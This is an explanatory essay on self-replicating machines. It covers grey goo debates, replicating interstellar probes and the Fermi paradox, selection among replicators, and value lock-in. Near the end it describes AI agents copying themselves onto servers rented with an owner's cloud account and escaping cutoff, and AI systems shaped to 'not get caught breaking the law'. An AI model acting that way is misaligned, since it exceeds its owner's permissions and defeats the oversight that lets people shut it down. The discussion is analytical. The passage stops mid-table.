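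The warning that made grey goo famous, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), came out in the same month as Freitas's paper. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines differed from earlier weapons because they could copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes only once, while "one bot can become many". He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas small groups might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies.

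Joy had doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He then judged that the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, was "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it did not happen in that time. Progress in molecular electronics was poor evidence about assemblers, which need much chemistry and machinery that circuits do not.

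Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research, as countries had given up biological weapons by treaty. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to these dangers, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Freitas and Merkle replied that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. Joy thought defences were dangerous too, since a swarm of protective machines might attack the biosphere by mistake. The defensive machines Freitas proposed wouldn't copy themselves, which makes such a mistake easier to contain, but they would still have to tell a replicator from a harmless speck.

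Scientists also disputed whether assemblers could exist. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, as in ordinary chemistry.

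Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes. Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If assemblers worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other means, and that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought very few reactions would work this way. He said that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the intended one.

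Neither Drexler nor Smalley won the argument outright. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas, but that doesn't show that they work. Smalley was right to ask for specific reactions, and Drexler mostly pointed to his earlier calculations. Smalley's case counts against the tough, diamond-like replicators in the grey goo forecast, but it doesn't rule out every dangerous replicator, because bacteria copy themselves in water without any steel.

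Smalley also worried that such fears would make nanotechnology lose public support. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." In Britain, comments by the Prince of Wales had led to newspaper headlines about grey goo in 2003, a member of the Royal Society's working group recalled in Physics World. Many experts at a workshop that year thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

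*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the full report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research into a more ordinary danger: the effects on health and the environment of nanoparticles, very small particles that don't copy themselves. This was a sensible priority in 2004, when people could already come into contact with nanoparticles and nobody could build a nanorobot. The priority was not a calculation of what nanorobots could do if someone built them.

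The biggest change came from Drexler himself, who argued with Chris Phoenix in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that useful molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explained that systems that don't replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient. He had already told Smalley that the alternative would be a desktop factory in which conveyor belts carry molecules to fixed machines that join them into larger and larger parts.

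A factory of the 2004 design could still make another factory, so the number of factories could grow exponentially. But it couldn't feed itself in a forest, because it would have no way to move about or digest leaves, and a manufacturer would have no reason to add these abilities. Drexler had already noted in 1986 that needing "vitamin" parts, which a replicator can't make for itself, would help to keep it under control.

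### Deliberate construction

The disputes were about what the machine could consume, where its heat would go, whether its chemistry would work and why anyone would build it. Nobody questioned that 36 doublings turn one machine into 69 billion, so a more precise growth calculation would not have settled them. The revised design gives manufacturers no reason to build an omnivorous replicator. That makes an accident much less likely, because someone would have to build one deliberately. Freitas had already written in 2000 that such machines were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. Drexler still believed in 2004 that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, though nobody could build one with the tools of the time.

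The remaining risk comes from people who want to cause harm. Freitas thought their best strategy would be to have the machines multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying themselves and switch entirely to destruction. While the machines are multiplying, defenders have the advantage of machines stockpiled in advance, which don't have to hide or reproduce, and breaking a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the stockpile still helps fully. His heat limit is also less reassuring here, since an attacker who only wants to kill living things doesn't have to convert them all into machines.

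An attacker would also need a motive. A weapon that consumed the whole biosphere would kill its owner too, so it would be useless for conquest. Joy answered that builders could make the machines attack only one region or one genetically distinct group. Such a weapon would be horrifying, but it would consume all the Earth's living matter only if its limits failed. Otherwise, that outcome would require an attacker who wanted to destroy everything.

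Grey goo might not be the first danger. In a reply to Finney on the same mailing list, another contributor argued that molecular manufacturing would affect war much earlier, by producing better jet fighters and then large numbers of nuclear weapons. Humanity would have to survive that arms race before anyone could release replicators. The same writer thought that real military strategies would be more devious than the ones in Freitas's paper. Freitas could not calculate what an intelligent enemy would try the way he could calculate the heat given off by a kilogram of machines.

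## What replicating space probes could reach, and what the empty sky implies

Exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics would allow, has produced designs such as Drexler's desktop factory and Binder's solar power system. Its most ambitious use so far is a plan to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy a spacecraft could reach. The plan may also offer a rare chance to check a forecast about replicators against observation, because if such probes are possible and other civilisations have built them, some should have arrived here.

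Some forecasters expect AI systems to invent near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of taking over AI research. The complaint in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is that people have thought hard about how capable the AI will be, but hardly at all about how difficult the technologies are. Epoch AI proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Define one technology precisely, such as a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
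2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters start with AI systems that are only as good as top human experts, in reply to the objection that nobody can predict what a much cleverer mind would think of. If a billion of these human-level systems could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. The argument is weaker in the other direction, because cleverer systems might need only a decade for work that would take human-level ones a century. Even then, forecasters would know which step they disagreed about.

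The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's solar power design. Older designs for space probes mostly skip the second step. They assume capable AI and begin with the engineering.

### A probe that builds a factory

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) adapts Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed ship that would fly past a nearby star. A self-replicating probe has to stop, so it must carry a heavy load of fuel for braking. With that fuel and its replication equipment, Freitas's probe would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, about 200 times as much as Daedalus. It would reach 12% of the speed of light, coast for 43 years to Barnard's star, and brake into orbit around a small moon of a giant planet.

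The probe would land a 443-tonne seed there. The seed would spend 500 years growing into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, which would then take another 500 years to build one new probe. The seed would grow slowly, by about 1.3% a year, doubling in mass every 52 years. But Freitas calculated that if it began building the probe at once, using only the machines it had brought, the work would take 390,000 years. If it grew for 1,000 years before starting, the factory could make three probes every two years.

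The design aims for full closure, but a few materials would add a great deal of work. Freitas estimates that the factory would have to dig up 60 billion tonnes of ore, two-thirds of it just to get enough molybdenum. Making chips is so slow that the seed would also need about 700 tonnes of chip-making robots, more than its own weight. Freitas proposes that some of the robots spend the first 267 years making more robots.

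Freitas called the design a demonstration that such a probe is plausible, not a set of blueprints. That is fair, because the Daedalus plans did not specify the materials for about 55% of the probe's non-fuel mass. He filled the gap with figures on what US industry consumed in the 1970s.

Self-replicating probes are worth building only for very large surveys. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that ordinary probes, each visiting one star, send back information faster when there are fewer than about 1,000 stars to explore. Replicating probes beat every kind of ordinary probe only in programmes that last more than 10,000 years and cover more than a million stars. A civilisation interested only in nearby stars would have little reason to build them.

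### Every galaxy within reach

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to launch replicating probes at hundreds of millions of galaxies. The journeys would take billions of years.

The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A tenth of the available energy would be used to launch rock into space, where robots would turn half of it into collectors that beam more power back to Mercury. On these assumptions, the first square kilometre could power the launch of enough rock in a year to make about 130 more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, even if each batch takes five years to process, and that most of it would leave in the last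 four.

Heat would probably make dismantling Mercury much slower. Pulling the planet apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the project would use about ten times that if only a tenth of its energy went into lifting material. If 1% of the total ended up as heat in the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate it away, hot enough to boil iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a concern about the core. However, their calculation allows for mirrors half a millimetre thick, and they think a film 500 times thinner would work on a light frame, so the swarm of mirrors might need only a small part of the planet.

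Magnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, so each probe would need fuel only to stop. The table gives the results for three kinds of braking rocket. The launch times are based on using the whole swarm only for launches.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, as a share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
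| Farthest target, in light-years | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Launch time if the replicator weighs 30 grams | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Launch time if it weighs 500 tonnes | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The replicator is the part that has to reach the new galaxy and start copying itself. It would then build another swarm and launch probes at the galaxy's stars, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

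Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. The mass of a probe depends on its speed v and on the speed u of its rocket exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light:

launch mass / final mass = exp(artanh(v) / u)

For the fission rocket, v is 0.5 and u is 0.0397, so the ratio is about a million. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a 31-tonne probe, which the table rounds up to 35 tonnes. These figures assume the engine extracts 90% of the theoretical energy from its fuel. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes, and launching the whole fleet would take about two days instead of half an hour.

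The formula also assumes that the probe consumes its own engine as it brakes, so the engine must keep working as it shrinks along with its fuel. With only 100 kg left, the fission rocket would still be travelling at 31% of the speed of light, and no known reactor can run on a few grams of uranium. Armstrong and Sandberg say they ignored other ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the galaxy's magnetic field.

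For dust, the number of probes needed for one to arrive safely is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous particles in each unit of volume. For the fastest probes on the longest trips, R is about 31. If there were ten times as much dust, R would rise to hundreds of trillions. At the two slower speeds R is below 2, so ten times as much dust would require at most about 1,000 probes per galaxy. Frank Drake (1985), an astronomer known for his work on alien civilisations, suggested that space might also contain undiscovered particles a centimetre or so across, which could destroy a fast ship. He acknowledged that studies of meteors did not support this idea, at least for the inner solar system.

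The six-hour launch time depends mostly on the replicator weighing 30 grams. A 500-tonne replicator, a little heavier than Freitas's seed, would raise the launch time 17 million-fold, to about 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the small figure by noting that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. But an acorn relies on soil, air and rain, and it doesn't have to build a solar power station on an asteroid. Still, 11,400 years is very short compared with the age of the galaxy, so their broader conclusion does not depend on the small replicator.

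It also depends on their assumption that machines can do any task a person can do. If the machines needed even one part that they could not make, the work on Mercury would stall, and so would the copying in every other galaxy.

### How far to trust such designs

Exploratory engineering has had some impressive successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed about 19 years early that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around most of the world. Epoch AI cites both cases but admits that it selected them, and that the record might look much less impressive if people could see all the failed attempts.

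These two cases were also easier to forecast than the probes. Tsiolkovsky's answer depended mainly on the speed of a rocket's exhaust, which he could estimate from known chemistry. The same equation, adjusted for relativity, gives the probe masses above, but the rest of the plan needs dozens of machines that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most of the steps have alternatives, such as shielding a probe instead of making it very thin. That is a good defence of the rockets and the launch system, but they offer no alternative to full automation.

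Even a flawless design would not show that anyone will build the probes, or when. Freitas's design is now 46 years old, and nobody has built even its seed. Armstrong and Sandberg first assume that humanity has "a collective burning desire to colonise the universe", and discuss real motives near the end. They argue that some groups would want to spread and others would want to escape, while a dominant group might launch first to stop both. These are plausible guesses about politics, but the physics of the design is not evidence for them.

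### Why no probes seem to be here

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked about aliens, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is that nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation, even though the galaxy has billions of stars much older than the Sun. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, Michael Hart calculated that starships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about two million if they stopped to found colonies. Since no aliens are here, he concluded that none exist in the galaxy.

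Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding replicating machines. He argued in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of his paper, that a civilisation would have to pay only for the first few probes. He put the cost at about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. If stars are five light-years apart and probes travel at 5% of the speed of light, each trip takes 100 years. If copying takes another 100 years, the probes advance five light-years every 200 years and explore the whole galaxy in four million years. With the rockets of 1980 they would need 300 million years, still a small fraction of the galaxy's age. The probes would carry on even if their makers died out.

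Tipler concluded that at most about one star system in 100 billion produces a civilisation that sends out probes, so humans are probably the only candidates in the galaxy. He admitted that the evidence was not fully conclusive, since advanced visitors could hide.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that Tipler had underestimated his machines, because probes that copied themselves without limit should already be consuming most of the mass in the galaxy. One of Freitas's probes would need about 100 doublings to produce machines that together weighed as much as all the galaxy's stars. Sagan and Newman reasoned that intelligent civilisations would see the danger, refuse to build such probes, and destroy any that they found.

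This explains why one careful civilisation might hold back, but not why every civilisation would, and as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* points out, Tipler's argument requires only one that doesn't. Tipler also suggested safeguards, such as tying the control program so closely to the copying program that a probe with faulty controls could not reproduce. How well such safeguards would work depends on how often copying errors get past them. A civilisation that tried to enforce restraint by destroying every replicator in the galaxy would probably need its own machines near every star, and those machines should be here too.

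Another reply, proposed in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), is that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially, so the absence of a galactic empire doesn't mean that nobody is out there. This is a reasonable objection to Tipler, whose later *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) assumes that expansion never stops once it begins. It is weaker against Armstrong and Sandberg, whose plan needs a few decades of rapid growth and then only two or three generations of probes.

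Freitas had designed such a probe himself, but he called the argument a sophism in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985). One weakness is that few people have looked for probes. He and Valdes had made a preliminary photographic search of two regions near the Moon's orbit where a probe might park, but a dormant machine on a small moon or asteroid could easily have been missed. The argument therefore counts much more strongly against probes that consume whole planets than against a few dormant ones.

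*Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, a more recent conference paper, calls the counter-arguments weak. It argues that other civilisations would have developed replicators because humans are already developing them, using 3D printing. But no printer yet makes all its own parts, so this work is better evidence of people's interest in replicators than of their ability to build them.

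### How surprising the silence is

The puzzle depends on expecting many civilisations. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including how often stars form, how many planets develop life and how long civilisations last. People normally enter a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed that doing so can make an empty galaxy look almost impossible when it isn't.

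"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses nine invented factors to illustrate the mistake of relying on single best guesses. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with a best guess of 0.1, so the best guesses multiply to one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none is only 3.7 × 10^-44. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100, but a few draws with huge numbers of civilisations pull it up. In half of the draws, the expected number is below nine.

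Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with published estimates, picking one at random for each factor and multiplying them. The average result was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy, but 30% of results were below one, which suggests roughly a 30% chance that humans are alone there. The chance that they are alone in the observable universe was about 10%.

Those figures may be too low, because published guesses tend to be overconfident. Sandberg and colleagues argue that current science leaves the chance of life starting on a suitable planet uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. That range rests partly on speculative models of chemistry, and a reader could reasonably prefer a narrower one. But the 30% figure does not depend on that range, and it is already high enough to make the silence unsurprising.

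Humans may also be early. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a later response to Armstrong and Sandberg, argues that advanced life becomes much more common as the universe ages. Humanity would then be among the first 1% of civilisations like it that will ever exist, and most of the others would not have had time to send anything.

### What the silence implies for humanity

That we have seen no probes is modest evidence that replicating probes don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 50% chance that they are feasible and a 30% chance that no other civilisation has ever arisen in the galaxy. If every civilisation that could send probes would do so, and people would certainly notice them, seeing none should lower the 50% to 23%. If there were only a 50% chance that other civilisations would send probes that people noticed, it should fall to 39%. Neither figure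 applies to replicators that stay in the solar system, which don't have to cross interstellar space.

The silence has made some people pessimistic about human survival, because it may mean that civilisations destroy themselves before they spread. Sandberg and colleagues consider this pessimism unfounded. If there would otherwise be millions of civilisations, self-destruction would have to be almost universal to explain the silence, since even a 99% rate would leave tens of thousands. Scientists are also far less certain about how often life begins than about how long civilisations last, so the silence is mainly a reason to think that life is rare.

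Replicators that destroy their makers are a particularly poor explanation for the empty sky, because the machines could go on spreading afterwards. The empty sky is therefore some evidence that machines seldom escape and fill the galaxy. It is almost no evidence about whether machines destroy their makers without spreading to other stars. Even the evidence about escaping machines is weaker than it looks, because if they had consumed the Earth long ago, nobody would be here to observe the sky.

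## Whether copying errors and competition would change what the machines do

Growth forecasts usually assume that the billionth machine does the same things as the first. Living things also copy themselves, and their distant descendants have become very different from the originals. If machines also evolve, the first machine's design will be a poor guide to what its distant descendants do.

### When replicators evolve

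A population of machines will evolve, even without genes, if it meets three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023) uses these conditions in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

Variation is the easiest condition for a designer to limit, because a machine can check its copies for mistakes. Inheritance is harder to remove, since a machine that passes nothing on isn't a replicator, but a designer can stop machines from passing on changes. In the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", machines store no program of their own and follow instructions from a central transmitter. A damaged machine might build a bad copy, but the fault never enters the program. This would suit factories on the Moon better than probes around other stars, because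 each instruction would take years to reach the probes.

A designer could also try to make every machine copy at the same rate, for example with a counter that stops each one after ten copies. But this limit works only while the machines copy the counter accurately. If one counter failed and the machine passed on the fault, its descendants would soon outnumber all the others.

Accurate copying prevents only accidental changes. Owners will modify their machines on purpose, and clever machines may redesign their own offspring. An error check won't prevent these deliberate changes, because whoever rewrites the program can also rewrite the check.

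### The error threshold

Suppose a machine's program has L elements, such as bits, and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u. The share of copies with no errors is

(1 − u)^L

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that the original type keeps its place in the population only if

s × (1 − u)^L > 1

where s is the original's advantage, meaning how many times as fast it copies itself as the faulty versions do. The table applies this to a program of a billion bits.

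| Copying errors | Average errors per copy | Perfect copies | Advantage the original needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 1 bit in a billion | 1 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| 1 bit in 100 million | 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 times |

Errors that leave a machine working almost as well as the original are more dangerous than fatal ones. A machine with a fatal error leaves no copies, so it can't compete with the original, but a slightly worse machine keeps copying and is harder to get rid of. If the error rate passes the threshold, these errors accumulate until no originals remain, though the originals' altered descendants may carry on copying.

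Digital error correction can make u, the chance of miscopying a bit, extremely small. A copier that gets one bit in a million wrong would make about a thousand errors in a billion-bit program. If it makes three separate copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, the vote fails only when at least two copies are wrong. That happens with a probability of about 3u², or three in a trillion, so 99.7% of programs would be copied without any errors.

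The machine can then compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the program, and refuse to run a copy whose checksum is wrong. A random error would get past a good 256-bit checksum about once in 10^77 tries. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the checking equipment works, so a burst of radiation that damages all three copies could make the vote give the wrong result. Still, engineers can probably keep accidental changes to software very rare. This makes Tipler's safeguard of tying a probe's control program to its copying program look more practical.

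### Errors in the hardware

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres*, argues that faults would build up in the hardware of self-replicating probes even "without a single bit being changed" in their computers.

He takes the idea from cell biology. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which themselves contain protein, so faulty ribosomes can build worse ones. Models from the 1970s showed two possible outcomes. Below a critical level of accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above it, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

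In Kowald's simple model of probes, the share of function that remains after n generations is

S(n) = q^n

and the time in years that a probe needs to build the next generation is

T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1)

In Kowald's model, copying slows as the probes get worse, and stops when they fall to 10% of their original function. Kowald assumes that each generation functions 5% less well than the last (q = 0.95), that stars are five light-years apart and that each trip takes 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They break down after 45 generations and never get beyond 225 light-years.

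The 5% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If each generation lost 0.01%, the same formula would give about 23,000 generations, enough to cover 115,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy.

The model also assumes that quality can only fall, but engineers have long used crude tools to make better ones. For example, they can make very flat metal plates by comparing three rough plates in pairs and scraping down the high spots. Kowald accepts that a civilisation could build probes that never run into an error catastrophe.

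His main argument is that nobody would want to. Extra inspection takes time and equipment, and an engineer who lives for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars. This is plausible for many civilisations, but like Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler, it has to hold for all of them, including any run by machines that don't age. The argument also matters little to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which probes fill a galaxy in two or three generations. Even if the probes lost 5% of their function with each generation, the third would still have 86% of the original function.

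### How long selection takes

Suppose one machine in a million has a change that lets it double in 11 months, while the ordinary type takes 12. After t months, the ratio of variants to ordinary machines is

10^-6 × 2^(t/11 − t/12)

Since 1/11 − 1/12 is 1/132, the ratio doubles every 132 months, or 11 years. The variant needs about 20 doublings, or about 219 years, to go from one in a million to equal numbers.

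Material would run out long before then. A million ten-tonne machines that doubled every year would outweigh Mercury after 45 years, and all the planets combined after 58. By then the variant would have risen from one in a million to only about 39 in a million, so a small advantage changes very little while growth is fast.

Von Neumann's scheme allows a replicator to make some other product each time it copies itself, and a variant that stopped making that product could gain a large advantage. Suppose a factory doubles every 12 months while half its output goes to its owners. A variant that gave them nothing might double in six months, and would catch up in 20 years. Selection would then act most strongly against production for the owners, which is what makes the machines useful to people. The owners would notice when the deliveries stopped, though, and could shut the factory down.

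Selection can also continue after growth ends. If machines wear out and the two original types compete for the vacant places, the 11-month variant still needs 219 years to catch up, but it now has enough time. If each owner instead replaces every worn-out machine with an identical one, the variant's share stays the same. Selection after growth therefore depends on who controls the vacant places. At the frontier, where nobody controls them yet, whoever arrives first takes them.

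### Forecasts of what selection would favour

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled such a frontier in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star.

If a colony launches N seeds, and must launch A of them for one to survive the trip, then the number of successful new colonies it founds is

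G = N / A

Hanson shows that G must be exactly 1 at the leading edge. If colonies there founded more than one new colony each, some could launch earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds, and still have descendants. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until colonists use all the resources they can to stay in front, and an average of only one seed per colony survives.

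Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind. Hanson compares the wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He notes that such a wave could have passed the solar system long ago and left it untouched. Astronomers could test this, because the wave should be visible somewhere as a wall of activity, though perhaps very far away.

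Hanson's conclusion depends on strong assumptions: colonists must differ in what they value, colonies must be free to act on those differences, and the process must run long enough for selection to work. *Space races*, a later analysis of how fast civilisations might spread, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations. Long-range plans like Armstrong and Sandberg's involve few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to act. Hanson thought his most serious omission might be slower waves of colonists, who could have quite different values and live on what the first wave left behind.

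The speed of light also limits what a colonist gains by burning more resources. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and makes it less than 1% faster. But if we ignore the expansion of space, the faster probe reaches a galaxy a billion light-years away nine million years earlier, which gives it plenty of time to claim the galaxy before the slower one arrives.

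The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to an economy of digital minds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, minds save money by handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nobody remains who can enjoy anything. In another, minds that spend time on play or friendship lose out to minds that only work. He presented these as possibilities, not predictions. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be global coordination to change which ways of life succeed.

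Hendrycks expects selection to start much sooner, among AI systems that companies and armies use. Customers will adapt the systems to different jobs, which creates variation. Developers will build new systems from old code, data and designs, so traits carry over. The systems that do best will spread because rivals copy them. He gives the example of a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". That company's system has more options, so it will tend to beat the systems of more scrupulous competitors. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this.

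Hendrycks's argument is weakest when users do the selecting, as in his own example of web browsers. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's monopoly behind it, but people left it for Chrome because Chrome worked better, so selection made browsers more useful. Hendrycks replies in effect that a system can also spread by only appearing useful, and that competition will push people to hand over more decisions until they no longer choose the next generation. His forecast is therefore much more convincing for a world where humans have already given up most of their control than for the years before that.

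*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes a more extreme version of the worry, in which AI systems copy themselves so quickly that competition removes the values their makers gave them. This assumes that good values never help a system to spread. Human evolution is a partial counterexample, since it produced affection and a sense of fairness. But people evolved among others of roughly equal power whose help they needed. Machines might cooperate with one another and still have no reason to include humans.

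### Agents that spread as text files

In 2026, a discussion began about a much simpler kind of replicator. OpenClaw is a free program that lets AI models carry out long tasks as agents. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe its personality and goals. The AI model it uses usually runs on a company's computers. A large model's files can take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files, so copying the agent is far easier than copying the model. An agent with access to its owner's cloud account could rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy the text files and start a second agent.

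These agents could meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They can edit their own files, pass on the edits, and differ in how well they raise money or avoid attention. Most edits would not break them, because an AI model can follow instructions that contain mistakes. Agents can also combine their files freely. A checksum would be little use because the agents would make the changes deliberately.

But these agents have very low closure. They need a server, a model and usually money, and the companies that supply these can cut them off. Cutting off an agent becomes harder if it can switch to a downloadable model on a computer that nobody monitors. The likely harm is closer to that of computer viruses than to human extinction, and would include scams, spam and wasted computing. Viruses can still be very hard to eliminate. Agencies from eight countries acted together against the Emotet malware in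 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

### How selection could stop

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could hold goals steady for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They call a feature of civilisation locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change within those limits.

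One proposed way to keep goals from changing is to store them digitally, correct any copying errors and keep copies in many places. AI systems would then run the institutions that pursue those goals. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opposition could interrupt such an institution.

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it control over robot soldiers and police. As later versions learn, the stored original can be reloaded to check that their goals haven't changed. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

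MacAskill also answers the objection that values have always changed. Past rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and faced interference from outsiders. Digital minds need not age, and their designers could choose what the minds want. A single world power, or defences no attacker could overcome, would prevent outside interference. He expects the variance in the future's value, which measures how widely possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century.

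A stored original is not a fully reliable check on later machines. Storing a goal exactly is easy, but present AI systems don't keep their goals in a separate file that engineers can protect while everything else changes. An original from 2100 might not understand the disputes of the year 5000 well enough to tell whether later machines had abandoned its goals. If its keepers taught it enough to judge, they might change its goals in the process.

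In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier work, Hanson doubts that one AI system would suddenly take over, and adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. The first objection is serious because global lock-in requires either one dominant power or a lasting agreement. The second matters much less because almost no forecaster needs to know whether goals would stay fixed for more than a billion years.

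### Between drift and lock-in

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that what our descendants are like will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That era probably ends when the first fast probes leave. An order sent later could take a very long time to catch a probe moving at nearly the speed of light, so the probe has to carry any rules with it from launch. Probes with identical, error-checked goals could follow the same rules in every galaxy without communicating. But if even one group launches its own probes first, a race to colonize can begin.

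The outcome also depends on whether a colony can defend what it has. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a future in which people have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, and asks whether good values would still lose to "locusts", which care only about expansion. They needn't lose if defence is easy, because colonists with other values could expand as fast as the locusts, hold the stars they reached, and then spend their resources on whatever they cared about. To do this, they would need to be patient and keep their original goals throughout the expansion. Selection would then affect only how they travelled, not what they did after settling.

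If attackers usually win, settling down is dangerous, and every colony has to keep putting resources into weapons for as long as it has rivals. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. This estimate assumes that almost all the value is kept if defence wins and almost all of it is lost otherwise. The commenter offered the figures as rough guesses, and there is no data on interstellar war to refine them.

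## How values decide which outcomes count as good

The guess that ignoring the locusts would lose 20% of the future's value depends on a view of what makes a future valuable, so two people can agree about everything self-replicating machines will do and still disagree about whether anyone should build them.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben agree on the chances of three outcomes if people build the machines. They score each outcome from −100 to 100, where 0 is a world that continues without the machines. "Displace" means that humans die out.

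| Outcome | Probability | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
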